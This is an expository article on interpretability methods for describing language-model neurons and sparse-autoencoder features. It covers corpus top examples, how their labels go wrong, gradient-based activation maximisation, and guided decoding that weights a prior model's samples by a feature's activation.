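# Generating text that activates a chosen language-model feature, with language-model priors and guided decoding

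## Neurons, dictionary features and the text that activates them

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It computes many thousands of internal quantities as it turns the text it receives into a prediction. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such networks, try to describe in plain words what each quantity responds to. They usually search a large collection of text for the passages on which the quantity is highest, and read those. Alternatively, they can have a language model write the passages. A program can steer the model's choice of words toward high values of the quantity, or a researcher can ask the model for passages that should produce high values and others that should narrowly fail to. Generated text can cover cases that existing collections lack, but it can also be odd or lopsided in misleading ways, so it matters how the text was produced.

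### From tokens to one number per passage

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage $x$ of $T$ tokens gives the model's probability for the whole passage, and averaging their negative logarithms gives the cross-entropy:

$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

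A low value means the passage is predictable to the model. Researchers use this as a measure of fluency, but it is a rough one because a phrase repeated twenty times is also predictable.

Most current models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the steps in a GPT-family model. Each token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers. In every layer, an attention step adjusts the vector using the other tokens that matter, and then a second step, the MLP, computes further on the result. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into next-token probabilities. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define a neuron as one of the intermediate dimensions inside the MLP, which is activated when its value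 is above zero. GPT-2 XL, the OpenAI model that much of the early work examined, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all. Each neuron has a value at every token, and in GPT-family models that value depends only on the token itself and the tokens before it.

Neurons are awkward things to describe, because a single neuron often activates on several unrelated kinds of input. Feldhus and Kopf trace this to superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the model's internal vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a few active entries from a large dictionary. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the activation of dictionary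 entry $i$ is

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ by adding up one fixed direction per entry, each multiplied by its activation. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and also penalises activation itself, so nearly all entries stay at zero on any given token. The largest of the three dictionaries had about 34 million entries, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One of them responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were essentially all mentions of the bridge, while weaker ones took in similar bridges, tourist attractions and other monuments.

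A neuron and a dictionary entry each give one number per token, so the methods for finding or writing text that activates them treat both alike. The word "feature" can refer to either.

Comparing whole passages requires reducing each passage's token activations to one number. The most common choice is the maximum, the activation at the strongest token. Templeton and colleagues used the mean when they ranked features on translated sentences about the bridge, and the last token when they fed the model short phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" to see which features activated. These measures can rank passages differently. If one four-token passage gives activations of 0, 9, 0 and 0 and another gives 3, 3, 3 and 3, the maximum favours the first, while the mean (2.25 against 3) and the last token both favour the second. The choice matters even more for generated text, because a program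 that writes for a high maximum needs only one triggering word and the rest of the text can be anything, whereas a program that writes for a high mean can raise its score by repeating the trigger.

### How researchers label a feature

The standard procedure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). As Lee and colleagues describe it, the OpenAI team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data through that model and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they kept the five excerpts with the highest single-token activations. They gave GPT-4 these excerpts, with the activation written beside each token, and it produced a short description, the label. To test the label, they used GPT-4 as a "simulator" that predicted the activation at each token of unseen excerpts, given only the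 label and the text. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) adapted the procedure to SAEs. They collected activations over 10 million tokens of web text and showed a Llama model 40 activating examples per feature, each 32 tokens long. They also changed the main test of a label to whether a second model can use it to tell activating passages from non-activating ones, because an SAE feature activates on less than 0.01% of passages.

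A feature's label depends on which examples the labelling model sees. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the strongest examples alone tend to be concise and specific but miss how the feature behaves at lower activations. Labels written from examples across the whole activation range cover more of the feature's behaviour but are sometimes too broad to be informative. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten top examples with five from each quartile of the activations, while *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses only top examples, cut to 32 tokens around the peak.

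A label, whatever its source, implies that the neuron activates on "all and only" the inputs the label picks out, as *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) puts it. A test therefore has to check whether the feature activates on everything the label covers and whether it activates on anything else.

The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, since the feature doesn't activate on "bus stop", and the label "stop after don't" is too narrow, since the feature also activates on "won't stop". The first label lacks what Templeton and colleagues call sensitivity (the feature activates reliably on text that fits the label), and the second lacks what they call specificity (when the feature is active, the concept is present).

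Top corpus examples give evidence about a label's specificity, at least for strong activations, but not about its sensitivity. The feature activated on every example, so a reader can check whether the label fits. Passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature never appear. Templeton and colleagues measured specificity by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand activating samples per feature. They had no rigorous measure of sensitivity that would scale, which they attributed partly to the difficulty of generating text about a concept in an unbiased way. Instead, they did a spot check with the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages.

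Adding random passages to the test does not solve this problem. A random passage seldom contains "stop", so the label "the word stop" correctly predicts that the feature will not fire on nearly all of them. EleutherAI therefore regards random counterexamples as weak evidence, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that broad labels can score well even when they are inaccurate. One remedy is to use harder negatives, which can be written or picked from the corpus. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* picks passages on which the feature does not fire but a closely related one does.

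*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features and their labels, had labelled as responding to web development instructions. Texts written from that label did not activate the feature at all. Its trigger was much narrower, the programming language Dart and related names such as "package:flutter", and texts written from the narrower label activated it strongly. The paper uses this case to promote a new labelling method, so it doesn't show how often public labels fail this badly. It does show that people can easily miss this kind of failure when they read a feature's top examples, because those passages presumably were about web development.

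### Maximising activation directly

Writing text from a label presupposes a label. One can also skip it and look directly for whatever input drives the feature highest. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, gave two reasons to try. If a corpus contains only grammatical sentences, the best corpus example will be grammatical whether or not the neuron cares about grammar. And if a neuron responds to both food words and sports words, which rarely occur together, the best example may show only one of the two. Paulo and colleagues supply a third reason: on their 10 million tokens, about 15% of the features in one large dictionary never activated at all, which leaves a researcher with nothing to read. (On a corpus closer to the dictionary's training data the share fell to 1%, so much of that gap comes from the choice of corpus.)

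For images the direct approach is simple enough. Start from noise and nudge every pixel in the direction that raises the activation, over and over; this is gradient ascent. Words do not allow small nudges. Poerner and colleagues first applied gradient ascent to the word vectors themselves, and the results landed between words, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real one (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). Their better method keeps, for each of five positions, a probability distribution $\mathbf{p}$ over the whole vocabulary, and feeds the network a blend of word vectors weighted by

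$$\mathrm{softmax}\left[\frac{\log \mathbf{p} + \mathbf{g}}{\tau}\right]$$

Here softmax turns scores into weights that sum to one, and $\mathbf{g}$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, which makes picking the highest-scoring word equivalent to drawing a word at random from $\mathbf{p}$. At a high temperature $\tau$, the blend is smooth and gradients can improve it. Gradually lowering $\tau$ pushes almost all the weight onto one word per position, and taking those words gives five real words.

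They tried this on a small model built from image captions, in which one network predicts the next word of a caption and another predicts visual features of the scene. The optimised strings activated neurons more strongly than the best strings from the corpus in both networks and at both layers tested (p < 0.001 each time). The neurons below are from the next-word network's output layer, where each neuron's activation is the score for one particular next word, so they are unusually easy to check.

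| Next word | Best corpus string | Optimised string | Activation, corpus | Activation, optimised | Activation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | a giraffe looks to its | fest stares stares to their | 10.64 | 13.22 | 1.24 |
| umbrella | a woman sitting under an | campbell lawn raincoat under an | 13.28 | 17.54 | 1.32 |
| race | finish line at a horse | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they | 9.45 | 13.32 | 1.41 |
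| windshield | the view through a car | logging jeep watch through cracked | 10.42 | 14.87 | 1.43 |

(The misspelling comes from the model's own dictionary.)

The optimised string for "race" includes motorcycles as well as horses, while the corpus string has only the horse. The optimised strings also contain "to their" and "under an", which suggests that the next-word network uses small grammatical words. Strings optimised for the visual network mostly lacked such words, although the best corpus strings for the same neurons contained them, so corpus search alone would have wrongly suggested that the visual network uses them too.

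"fest stares stares to their" is hard to interpret without knowing that the answer is "left". The string doesn't show whether "fest" raises the activation or just doesn't lower it. Poerner and colleagues assumed that a higher activation means a better representation of the neuron. The table gives a fair reason not to take this assumption too far, since the giraffe example has a lower activation but explains more about the neuron.

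The problem is worse in a larger model. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) ran gradient ascent on 924 neurons of BERT, a transformer with a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. They optimised inputs one token long, without requiring the result to be a real word. These inputs reached an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each neuron, found by trying the entire vocabulary, averaged 1.28. But the optimised inputs did not resemble any word. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.124, lower than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit".

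Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words use only about 3% of what a neuron can do, and that descriptions in terms of single words are therefore unfaithful. They also accept that the optimised inputs may be adversarial, meaning that the optimisation found an unusual region of the input space where activations are high for no interpretable reason. This second explanation seems at least as plausible. BERT ordinarily receives real tokens, so an activation that no token can produce is weak evidence of how the neuron normally works. The team also tested single words without context, which may suit neurons in the upper layers poorly and partly explain the low figure of 1.28. The optimisation itself worked. When the team maximised a group of 250 neurons chosen because a certain word activated them strongly, that word was nearest to the optimised input in 67% of cases.

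Their advice for single neurons was to add a regulariser or a prior, something that pulls the search back toward inputs the model might really meet. Researchers working on images had already reached for generative models to do this. For text the obvious candidate is a language model, whose probabilities measure how ordinary a passage is. In the simplest form one looks for the passage that maximises

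$$f(x) + \lambda \log p(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the feature's activation on the passage, $p(x)$ is the probability that the language model gives it, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. At $\lambda = 0$ this is plain maximisation, "fest" and all. A very large $\lambda$ returns bland text that may not activate the feature.

### Three roles for a language model

A language model can enter the process in quite different ways, and they produce different evidence.

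A language model can supply the probabilities for generating the text. A program writes a passage token by token from the model's next-token probabilities, favoring tokens that raise the feature's activation. This model is called the prior model, and it may be the same as the subject model, whose feature is under study. The prior model's probabilities limit what the program can find. For example, text for a feature that responds to garbled code will be hard to find if the prior model assigns garbled code a very low probability.

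A language model can also propose edits during a search. The program holds a set of candidate passages, the model suggests rewordings or fills in blanks, and the program measures the activation each new version produces and keeps the best. Fluency then depends on what the model proposes and on whether the selection rule counts fluency. If the search selects only for the highest activations, a series of individually plausible edits can still produce strange text.

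The text can also come from a language model that follows instructions. A researcher gives the model a plain-language label for the feature and asks for passages that fit it, or for counterfactuals, which differ from an activating passage in a single respect. If the model doesn't see the activations while it writes, researchers can use the resulting activations to test the label, which they cannot do with an optimised string's activation. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary of work by Bills and colleagues, describes an early use in which GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to a label and then revised the label in light of the neuron's activations, which raised the scores.

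EleutherAI tried the simplest version in 2024. A model wrote ten passages from each of 300 labels for GPT-2 features, and the generation score was the number of passages that activated the feature. For a significant fraction of the labels, the passages failed to activate it. EleutherAI could not tell whether those labels lacked essential context or the model was not good enough at writing from them, and any low generation score has the same ambiguity. A label that is too broad can also score high. If a feature activates only on "don't stop", the label "the word stop" would still score well if the model happened to write "don't" before "stop" every time. Passages that almost contain the concept would expose the error, but EleutherAI found that year that models were not very good at writing them.

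## How top corpus examples misled researchers about neurons in BERT and GPT-2 XL

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that a theme shared by all of a neuron's top corpus examples can be misleading, even though it is some evidence of what the neuron responds to. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Jing Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested some of the best-scoring labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. On average, the neurons failed to activate on about a third of the text that fitted their labels.

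### A clear theme in each corpus, but not the same theme

Bolukbasi's team found that a single neuron in BERT can appear to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. The same illusion arises for linear combinations, which are weighted sums of several neurons' activations. A researcher who used only one collection of text could settle on a clear label and have no reason to doubt it.

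Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to two causes: common corpora cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences, and the geometry of BERT's representation space contributes to the effect. If sentences with similar meanings have similar internal vectors, a narrow corpus is enough to give a neuron's top examples a shared theme, even when the neuron doesn't represent that theme specifically. Suppose each sentence has just two coordinates, and a neuron's activation is their sum. In one corpus, questions about cooking sit near (4, 1) and questions about visas near (1, 2), so the cooking questions rank highest, with activations near 5 against 3. Another corpus has no cooking questions but contains accounts of battles near (2, 4) and chemistry near (1, 3), so the battles rank highest, with activations near 6 against 4. A reader would call it a cooking neuron or a battle neuron depending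 on the corpus. Almost any other weighting of the two coordinates would also rank one cluster highest.

A neuron may therefore track a concept across all text, only within one dataset, or only in a small region, such as the few sentences that activate it most. A list of top examples looks the same in all three cases. The obvious precaution is to check a hypothesis on several corpora.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) should help somewhat, since part of the problem is that neurons mix concepts. Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet by hand, and found that the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts and were much harder to interpret. But SAE features still depend on the corpus. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) labelled and scored about 250 features per experiment using text from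 the Pile (a general collection), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and GitHub. They then measured the share of variation in scores that came from stable differences between features, where 1 means that the corpus makes no difference and 0 means that the score reflects nothing lasting about the feature. For the small model Pythia-160M, the share was 0.03 when a second model had to predict activations token by token, and 0.15 when it only had to pick out activating passages.

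Some of this is legitimate, because a feature for program code should score badly on Wikipedia. But the Pile and C4 are both general text, and their ten best-scoring features overlapped less than chance would predict. A new random sample from the same corpus could change the ranking just as much. The samples were small, though, with 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens per corpus, compared with the 10 million that Paulo and colleagues used. Rare features must have had few examples, and a larger sample would probably make the scores more stable.

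### Testing labels on text that should and should not activate the neuron

Huang's team tested the "all and only" reading of a label by counting two kinds of error. Let $L$ be the test inputs that fit the label and $A$ the test inputs on which the neuron's activation is above zero. A perfect label makes the two sets identical, and two fractions measure how far a real label falls short:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|L \cap A|}{|L|} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|L \cap A|}{|A|}$$

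Precision falls when the neuron stays silent on text that fits the label, and recall falls when the neuron activates on text that doesn't. (In the terms of Templeton and colleagues, precision here measures sensitivity and recall measures specificity.)

The team drew 300 labels at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's test. Those 1,700 labels covered about the top 0.6% of all neurons. To check precision, the team had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence around each. To check recall, they searched a large corpus for token sequences that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit the label. In a manual check, more than 95% of the sentences were valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles poorly because it processes text as tokens, not letters. The team therefore used a program to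 check labels about spelling.

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. Labels paired with random neurons scored about zero on the combined measure, so GPT-4's labels carried some information. But within this top group, labels that scored higher in OpenAI's test did not do better in the new one (the correlation was −0.1).

One neuron had the label "days of the week", but it also activated consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and the days it failed to activate on did not follow "on". Days of the week very often follow "on" in ordinary text, so passages with a high activation tend to contain both, and a person or a model reading them will pick out the days. More examples of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because that takes a passage with a day but no "on", or with "on" but no day.

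Another neuron had a label about small or minor changes. Huang and colleagues took sentences that fitted the label and replaced the key adjective with its opposite, so that a pandemic's "negligible" impact became "drastic". The activations were about as high as before. The neuron seems to respond to descriptions of a change's size, whether small or large, but the label covered only small changes. When the team manually reviewed 100 labels with recall errors, at least six involved opposites. Most of the others involved a separate, coherent theme with no evident connection to the label, as one would expect if neurons mix concepts.

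The recall figure probably understates the quality of the labels a little. OpenAI's method shows GPT-4 the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly, while the new test counted any activation above zero. A label could therefore describe the strong activations well and still score lower on recall. Recall also depends on how many sentences came from each source. The precision figure is harder to dismiss, since it comes from plain sentences that contained exactly what the label described.

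### How a wrong label gets a high score

OpenAI described labels that scored 0.8 or more as accounting, according to GPT-4, for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. That is a claim about the top, and the score was nearly blind to everything else. OpenAI computed it on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts all contain "2000", and the label predicts them correctly. The mistake can show only if a random excerpt happens to contain "2001". If a fraction $q$ of the corpus does, the chance of catching it is

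$$1 - (1 - q)^5 \approx 5q$$

If one excerpt in a thousand is of this kind, the test reveals the mistake about 0.5% of the time. The rest of the time, the label can get a perfect score even though half of what it covers is wrong.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested how general the problem is. They took neurons with known correct concepts, marked extra random inputs as containing the concept until the number of marked inputs had doubled, and checked whether the score fell, as it should. With inputs sampled evenly from the whole dataset, the correlation between the concept and the activation fell for 99.9% of neurons. With half the inputs taken from the top activations and half at random, it fell for only 60%. When they scored on top activations alone, the score never fell. They give this as the reason labels with very high scores did so poorly in Huang's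 test.

Larger sparse autoencoders make this problem worse. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that features become rarer and more specific as autoencoders grow, so a label is more likely to be too broad and a random passage is less likely to reveal the error.

### Whether the labelled neurons affect the output

A neuron can track a concept without the model using that neuron. To test whether the model uses it, Huang and colleagues copied activations from one prompt to another. GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" and "The year after 2000 is". If a neuron carries the year, then copying its value from the 2000 prompt into the 2023 prompt should change the answer from 2024 to 2001.

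They ran tests of this kind for common concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, swapping from 1% to 100% of the neurons in a layer. Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels changed the output about as often as neurons chosen at random, except on number tasks, where they changed it somewhat more often. Neurons whose activation closely followed the concept changed the output far more often than either group. In the first layer, the best-matching 20% of neurons accounted for about 80% of the effect.

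The comparison favours the best-matching neurons, because the team used the test inputs to pick them. Even so, some neurons did have an effect, and the labels did not lead to them. The labels are not the only problem, because the team found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. This suggests that single neurons are too small a unit for this purpose. Activating text, whether from a corpus or a writer model, could not have settled the matter, because it shows what activates a neuron but not what effect the neuron then has.

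### The same sentences in Serbian

A corpus can also mislead by leaving out kinds of text. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one alphabet into the other, so researchers can change a sentence's script without changing its words.

Karne took 300 sentences from a benchmark of professional translations and prepared each in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote paraphrases, which native speakers checked and corrected. Karne studied SAE features from Gemma-3-27B, using labels from Neuronpedia. A feature qualified for a sentence if it activated on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase and its label described meaning rather than spelling or language. Karne then counted how often the feature failed to activate on other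 versions of the same sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

Rewording alone stopped a feature from activating in 7% to 15% of cases. Translating the text into Serbian did so more often, and at layer 53 features failed to activate on the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as on the Latin one. A feature labeled "mice" activated on a sentence about diabetic mice in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of text that are common in training data. Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of web pages, and most of it is probably in Latin script. A list of top examples drawn from mostly English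 text would not show these failures.

A miss doesn't always mean that the feature failed to respond to its concept. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand. The label fitted the feature's top examples at least partly in 92% of them, but the labelled concept was present in the missed sentence in only 58%. In the other 42%, something else must have activated the feature on the English and Russian versions, so the label was incomplete. Karne also read activations only at the last token of each sentence. Translation often changes which word comes last, and a feature that activated earlier would count as a miss. The two Serbian versions have the same words in the same order, so the comparison between them is the most trustworthy part of the study.

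### The rest of the activation range

Even with a broad corpus and a careful reader, the top examples show only a tiny part of what a neuron does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how much the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on every image. The 15 images that activated a neuron most accounted for 0.26% of its total effect on average, and the top 100 for 1.5%. The top tenth of all images accounted for only 31%. A neuron can also respond to different things at different activation levels. Neuron 136 responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones.

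These proportions won't carry over to SAE features, which are zero on nearly all text, so their whole effect must come from the few passages that activate them. The difficulty remains within those passages. Labels that Paulo and colleagues produced from top examples lost the most accuracy on weak activations, and scoring them only on top examples would have hidden this loss.

### What corpus examples do well

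A corpus search found "on Google" and "on Facebook". A writer model given only the label "days of the week" will write about Mondays and Thursdays, and perhaps about months as a near miss, but nothing in the label would lead it to write about Facebook. The written sentences in Huang's test could show that a neuron did not activate on text that fitted its label, but only the corpus could show what else activated it. A large enough corpus also shows how often each trigger occurs, which helps researchers work out what a feature mostly does in practice.

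Corpus examples are also cheap, because one pass over a corpus records the activations of every feature. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling a million SAE features from such a pass at about $200. Checking the labels costs more, roughly $590 per 100,000 features when Llama does this by picking out activating passages, but that is still under a cent per feature. A passage written for one feature is rarely useful for another, so the cost of writing passages rises with every feature added.

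The people who assemble a corpus make choices, as the Serbian results show, but not with a particular feature in mind. GPT-3.5 wrote its sentences specifically for the test, and they sound artificial, as in "Time management is key to achieving success in any endeavor." The prompt included an instruction to avoid putting the tested word at the start of a sentence. A neuron that behaves differently there, or in slang or in a table, could pass the precision test without anyone noticing the difference.

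Text written from a label can also mislead, because it omits whatever the label omits. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that responds to pets. If the label is "dog", every passage written from it will activate the neuron, and the label will look perfect because none of the passages are about cats. An ordinary corpus has plenty of passages about cats, and they will be among the neuron's top examples.

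## Guided decoding, from Plug and Play image synthesis to text

Guided decoding generates text from a language model while favouring continuations that raise a score. When the score is a feature's activation, the method doesn't need a written label for the feature, so the text can include triggers that a label would leave out. The technique developed from work on images, and the text versions use the same formula and have some of the same difficulties.

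### Searching only among plausible images

Plain gradient ascent on pixels tends to produce "fooling" images, which activate a neuron strongly but look nothing like the photographs that normally activate it. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, avoided them by not searching over pixels at all. They started from a generator, a network already trained to turn a list of numbers (a code) into a realistic image, and looked for the code $\mathbf{y}$ that maximises

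$$\Phi_h(G(\mathbf{y})) - \lambda\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert$$

Here $G(\mathbf{y})$ is the image the generator produces from the code $\mathbf{y}$, and $\Phi_h$ is the activation of neuron $h$. At each step, the program backpropagates the gradient from the neuron through the image and the generator to the code. The search can therefore find only images that the generator can produce. The penalty on large codes is small ($\lambda = 0.005$), and the program also keeps every entry of the code roughly within the range that real images produce.

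The team preferred synthesising images to browsing photographs partly because a photograph doesn't show which of its contents activate the neuron. If a picture of a lawn mower on grass activates a neuron, the neuron may be responding to the mower, the grass or both. The image they synthesised for the lawn-mower neuron also contained grass, which they took as evidence that the neuron responds to grass. But the generator had also learned from photographs, so it may tend to add grass under mowers whether or not the neuron responds to it. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) raise the general objection that with a learned prior, it can be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the prior.

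The generator also produced poor images of human and animal faces, so a neuron that responds to faces could have looked less interpretable than it was. It did produce good images for a classifier of places, even though it had learned from ImageNet, which contains mostly pictures of objects.

Repeated searches tended to produce nearly the same picture. For the neuron that stands for cardoons, a thistle-like plant, the results were close-ups of a single plant on a green background, much like the nine photographs that activated the neuron most. Random photographs of cardoons were more varied. Examples optimized to activate a neuron can therefore be realistic but show as little variety as the top examples from a corpus.

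Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, dealt with this by sampling images instead of looking for the best one. They multiplied two probabilities, $p(x)$ for how ordinary an image is and $p(y \mid x)$ for how confidently a classifier assigns it to class $y$, and changed the image in many small steps, each of them equal to

$$\Delta x = \epsilon_1 \nabla_x \log p(x) + \epsilon_2 \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) + \epsilon_3 z$$

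The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the image toward a typical image of any kind, the $\epsilon_2$ term moves it toward the class, and the $\epsilon_3$ term adds random noise $z$ so that the process keeps exploring. Setting $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_3$ to zero leaves plain gradient ascent, which can produce fooling images. The best version applied the same rule to a generator's codes, with a learned prior over them.

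The name "plug and play" refers to the second probability, which a researcher can swap without retraining the generator. Nguyen's team swapped in a hidden neuron that earlier work had identified as a face detector. The samples included several types of human face, dog faces, and objects that barely resembled faces, such as the windows of a house, whereas searching for a single maximum would have produced only one of these.

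### Natural images helped people more

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether synthetic images help people understand a network. The study looked at feature maps, groups of neurons that apply the same filter at different positions in an image. Participants saw nine images that activated a feature map strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

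Participants chose correctly 92% of the time with natural reference images and 82% with synthetic ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster on average with natural images. This first experiment had only 10 participants, all familiar with such networks. The gap was wider under the same conditions (91% against 72%) in a second experiment with 23 people, 13 of them laypeople.

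The synthetic images came from the method of Olah and colleagues, which randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image during optimisation and adjusts the search so that fine-grained noise builds up less easily. The method uses these hand-designed restrictions instead of a generative prior, which would constrain the images much more. The synthetic images produced activations about ten times as high as natural images did. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimisation early to match the natural activations, the resulting images hardly resembled anything meaningful.

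The study therefore doesn't show how well images from a generator would have done. They might well have closed part of the gap, since they look more like the photographs in the test. The task also favoured natural images, because the photographs that participants judged came from the same collection as the natural references. Borowski's team defend this choice because people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. That is reasonable, but the task couldn't measure how well a method helps a researcher find triggers that the collection lacks.

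### Weighting text by its activation

For text, the prior model supplies $p(x)$. A feature has an activation instead of a class probability, so $\exp(\beta f(x))$ takes the classifier's place, where $f(x)$ is the activation on the whole passage and $\beta$ sets how much it counts:

$$p_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,e^{\beta f(x)}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{\beta f(x)}$$

The exponential is not an arbitrary choice. Suppose we want a distribution $q$ over passages that has a high average activation but stays close to the prior model. A standard measure of how far $q$ has moved is the KL divergence, $\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. We then maximise

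$$\sum_x q(x)f(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

subject to the probabilities summing to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one passage to another gains nothing, so $f(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$ must be the same for every passage. Solving for $q(x)$ gives the weighted distribution above. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, state the same result with a temperature $T$ in place of $1/\beta$.

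Suppose the prior model can write only three sentences. The first is common and doesn't activate the feature, the second activates it weakly, and the third is rare and activates it strongly.

| Sentence | Activation | Prior probability | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.900 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Second | 2 | 0.099 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Third | 8 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
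| Average activation | | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 |

At $\beta = 1$, the three weights are $0.900 \times e^0 = 0.900$, $0.099 \times e^2 \approx 0.732$ and $0.001 \times e^8 \approx 2.981$. Dividing each by their sum, $Z \approx 4.61$, gives the probabilities in the table. The third sentence's probability rises abruptly as $\beta$ increases. The sentence is still rare at $\beta = 0.5$, overtakes the first at about $\beta = 0.85$, and is practically the only one that appears by $\beta = 2$.

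The most probable passage under $p_\beta$ is the one that maximises $f(x) + \lambda \log p(x)$ with $\lambda = 1/\beta$, the simple objective that combines activation and fluency. Sampling uses the same trade-off but returns a range of passages. At $\beta = 1$, the second sentence still appears about one time in six, so a researcher can learn that the feature also has a weaker trigger.

No single value of $\beta$ works well for every feature, because features have different scales. If one feature peaks at 3 and another at 60, the same $\beta$ could leave the first almost unaffected and push the second to its maximum. Dividing each feature's activation by its highest activation in the corpus would make values of $\beta$ more comparable across features.

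SAE features are zero on nearly all text, and $e^0 = 1$, so most passages keep their original weight. Suppose one in 10,000 passages sampled from the prior activates the feature, always with activation $a$. Then most samples from the weighted distribution will activate it only if $\beta a$ exceeds about 9.2, the natural logarithm of 9,999.

Sampling from this distribution is hard because $Z$ is a sum over every possible passage, and a language model generates one token at a time, before the finished passage's activation can be computed.

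### Drawing many passages and keeping the best

The simplest approach is best-of-N sampling. The prior model writes $N$ passages as usual, a program measures the activation on each, and the researcher keeps the highest. It needs no gradients, it works with any feature, and every passage is ordinary text from the prior model. But if a feature activates in one of 10,000 samples, the chance of finding at least one activating passage in 10,000 draws is

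$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

If a feature activates in about one of 10,000 samples, it takes about 30,000 draws to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that activates it. If the feature activates in one of a million samples, 10,000 draws succeed about 1% of the time.

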